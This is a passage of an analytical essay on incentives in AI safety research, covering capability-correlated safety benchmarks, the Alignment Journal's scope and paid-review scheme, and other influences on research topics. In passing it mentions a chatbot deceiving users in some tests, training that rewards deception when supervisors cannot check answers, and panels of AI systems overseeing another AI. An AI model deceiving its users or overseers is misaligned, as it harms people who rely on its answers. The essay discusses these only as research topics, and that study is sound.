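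Suppose a paper presents a training method that raises a model's truthfulness score from 50 to 58 but also makes the model generally more capable, and models at that new level of capability usually score 57. Only about one of the eight points is then a gain specific to truthfulness. The other seven would probably have arrived with the next, larger model even if no one had worked on safety. Ren and colleagues therefore want benchmark designers to report how strongly their benchmarks correlate with capability and to look for tests where the correlation is low.

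One can accept their numbers and still object to the remedy. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, and its users benefit, even if the improvement came from general ability. A low correlation does not guarantee a good test, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability. If reviewers started to reward low correlations, designers could get them with small, noisy tests. The advice works better as a guide to where safety researchers' effort adds most than as a definition of safety.

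Ren and colleagues' comparison of models and tests can't show whether conference incentives produced these benchmarks, because it didn't compare researchers working under different rewards. Most of the affected tests use questions in ordinary language, which more capable models understand better, so scores would correlate with capability even if the designers had never wanted a publication. Incentives could still affect which tests become popular. Researchers can keep publishing papers that report progress on a benchmark if each new model does better on it, but they may soon stop using one on which nothing improves. One test would be to compare the correlations for safety benchmarks from conference papers with those for benchmarks that companies built for their own use. NeurIPS also published *Safetywashing*, which counts against a simple story that blames conferences.

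### A journal for work that conferences miss

The founders of the Alignment Journal are more certain that conferences distort the field. They argue in the journal's plans that machine learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities at the expense of long-term conceptual understanding. They say conference reviewers come from a restricted pool and are rushed and poorly motivated, and that conferences often have no place for research beyond conventional computer science. Older journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. Forums are fast, but only the most popular posts reliably get close attention from experts.

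These are all judgments by people with experience of the field, not backed by a count of good papers that conferences rejected. The noise in conference reviewing is well documented, but it affects every subject. A specific bias against conceptual alignment work is harder to establish, because conferences did accept papers such as *The Off-Switch Game*.

The Alignment Journal's main rule is that a paper's claim must still matter after the "deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". For example, a finding that one chatbot deceives its users in 12% of tests loses most of its interest when the company withdraws the chatbot, but a proof that a certain kind of training rewards deception whenever the supervisor can't check the answers would still matter. The journal welcomes experiments that test a general claim of this sort, as well as rigorous studies of misalignment in the most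 advanced systems.

Editors reject several common kinds of paper without review. These include new benchmarks and datasets, evaluations of a model's capabilities or tendencies that offer no conceptual advance, and interpretability studies that report what they found inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Editors also reject training tricks supported mainly by better scores, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, thin position papers, and surveys without deep synthesis.

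That is close to a list of what the benchmark culture is said to overproduce, but the rule also excludes important work. A finding that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users behaves dangerously matters a great deal this year, even if it will be useless in three years. The journal can leave such work to the conferences, which already publish it, but this would be a bad rule for the whole field.

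The journal also says it wants more negative results, such as impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason. This addresses one of the main reasons to avoid risky projects, because a researcher who spends a year trying to prove that a safety method works, and finds out why it can't, would still have a paper. But the researcher has to find a reason for the failure that others can learn from, and the organisers didn't initially plan to publish replications of experiments.

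The rule against deletion-prone claims doesn't stop researchers from splitting a study. A theorist can prove a result for a simple case, publish it, and then publish a slightly harder case. The journal's policy on earlier publication does help, because it lets authors expand a conference paper only if they add something substantial. Proofs left out of the original and minor variations on its experiments don't qualify. The journal also doesn't require strict novelty, so authors have less reason to present a useful synthesis as a discovery.

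### Paying reviewers

Since reviewers gain little from reading a paper closely, the Alignment Journal decided to pay them. One proposed scale starts with $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper submitted a week early would earn $600. An excellent one submitted two weeks early would earn $1,200, and the reviewer could receive another $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract".

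The reviewer abstract is a public summary of one to three paragraphs, printed beside the authors' abstract. It covers the paper's strengths and weaknesses, its relation to earlier work, and who should read it. A hiring committee could learn more from this specialist's opinion of a candidate's paper than from the name of a conference. But only accepted papers get one, and authors who strongly dislike the text may withdraw the paper, so reviewers have some reason to be gentle.

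The founders tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the abstract. They estimated the total at about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors afterwards. The abstracts caused very little conflict.

The trial offered money to every reviewer, so it had no unpaid comparison group, and the conference's own deadlines could explain the prompt reports. When the founders described the results, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payments. The slow replies are consistent with the scheme, which paid for the report and the abstract but not for the discussion between those two stages.

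The founders recognise that payment creates its own targets, since paying by the page gives an editor with a fixed budget a reason to prefer short papers. On the proposed scale, a standard review of a 40-page paper costs $900 before bonuses, and reviews of two 20-page papers cost $500 each. Splitting the work would cost the journal $100 more in total, but each paper would look cheaper. The founders expect to adjust the payments, and to scrap them if the effects are perverse.

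AI may change what reviewers are paid to do. The Alignment Journal does not ban authors or reviewers from using AI tools, and it describes a pilot in which the AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI-written review. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine aspects of quality. The AI reviews were best at catching technical errors and weak at judging novelty and significance. If that pattern lasts, checking a proof will become cheap, and paid experts will be most useful for judging whether the theorem was worth proving.

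### The first submissions

The Alignment Journal opened to all authors on 22 October 2026, according to MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (*The Alignment Journal*, 2026). At that point the journal listed four papers under review and had filled three of their nine reviewer places.

One of the four papers is about when a panel of AI systems can safely approve another AI's actions even though no member of the panel is trustworthy. Suppose an owner cares equally about profit and safety, one AI reviewer cares only about profit, and another cares only about safety. If actions go ahead only when both reviewers expect them to improve on the status quo, any approved action must also be better for the owner, though neither reviewer shares the owner's aims. The paper works out the general condition for this and includes experiments with existing models, but its main claim doesn't depend on any of them.

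Another paper extends a known theorem that a sufficiently general and competent agent must contain a model of its surroundings. The original theorem covered only agents that never act at random and can observe everything. The new paper drops both assumptions and requires less competence. Real agents can seldom observe everything, so this is a worthwhile improvement, but it is also incremental. Theorists do incremental work too, so a venue without benchmarks will still receive some.

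The remaining two are a mathematical study of when optimising an imperfect stand-in for human values ends in catastrophe, which is Goodhart's law in its most severe form, and a review of the weaknesses of more than 20 proposals for controlling superintelligent AI. All four papers fit the journal's scope, as expected, since the editors had published that scope and invited selected authors to submit. We can't tell from the papers whether the journal caused anyone to do conceptual work or only gave existing work another place to be published. The editors could learn more by asking every author where else they had sent the paper, what the reviewers there said, and whether they would have started the project without the journal.

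The founders have warned that poor execution could turn the journal into a "status-chasing bottleneck". Their plan creates this risk because they want publication to bring prestige and intend to give awards such as paper of the year. If employers came to expect a paper there, researchers would learn to write theorems that please eight senior editors, much as others learn to beat benchmarks. The founders promise to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. Those figures could all be excellent even if researchers were chasing status, so outside experts would also have to judge the papers.

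### Other reasons for the mix of work

If alignment researchers do produce too many evaluations and too little theory, conferences are one possible cause and access to models is another. Since 2023, anyone with a modest budget has been able to test a capable chatbot or download an open model and examine its internal activity. Students can now run experiments that once needed a company's help, and people tend to do more of what becomes easier. Automation has made this research easier still. The Alignment Journal points to *Mirror*, a journal of AI interpretability in which language models do all the research and writing.

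Funders choose topics more directly than conferences do. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. A researcher who needs a salary may choose a topic from that list without caring about NeurIPS. One funder's preferences could also influence both whom the field trains and what it publishes, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund has contributed to the Alignment Journal and MATS thanks grantmakers from that fund.

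Researchers' expectations about AI progress also affect what they work on. Someone who thinks AI will surpass people within three years has little reason to start a ten-year theoretical programme and good reason to test the models that companies are about to release. From outside, this choice looks the same as short-termism caused by deadlines. Publication checks at companies, like those a former OpenAI employee described, could have a similar effect.

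These explanations lead to different expectations, which researchers could check by sorting several years of papers and forum posts by topic.

| If the main cause is | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Conference rewards | More benchmark work in conference papers than in the same people's forum posts |
| Access to models | A shift towards experiments in papers and posts alike, soon after new models become available |
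| Funders' tastes | Changes of topic after calls for proposals, mainly among people who depend on grants |
| Short timelines | More work on current models by people who expect rapid progress, even if they have secure jobs |
| Company rules | Fewer unflattering findings from a company's staff than from outsiders who study the same models |

Several of these explanations could be true at once and reinforce one another. A funder may prefer experiments because they lead to conference papers, which make a grant easier to defend. The comparison between people's papers and their own posts would be the most informative about the influence of conferences, because it holds the researcher's interests, funding and beliefs about the future roughly constant. It would still need care, since people may post an idea because it is too speculative for a paper.
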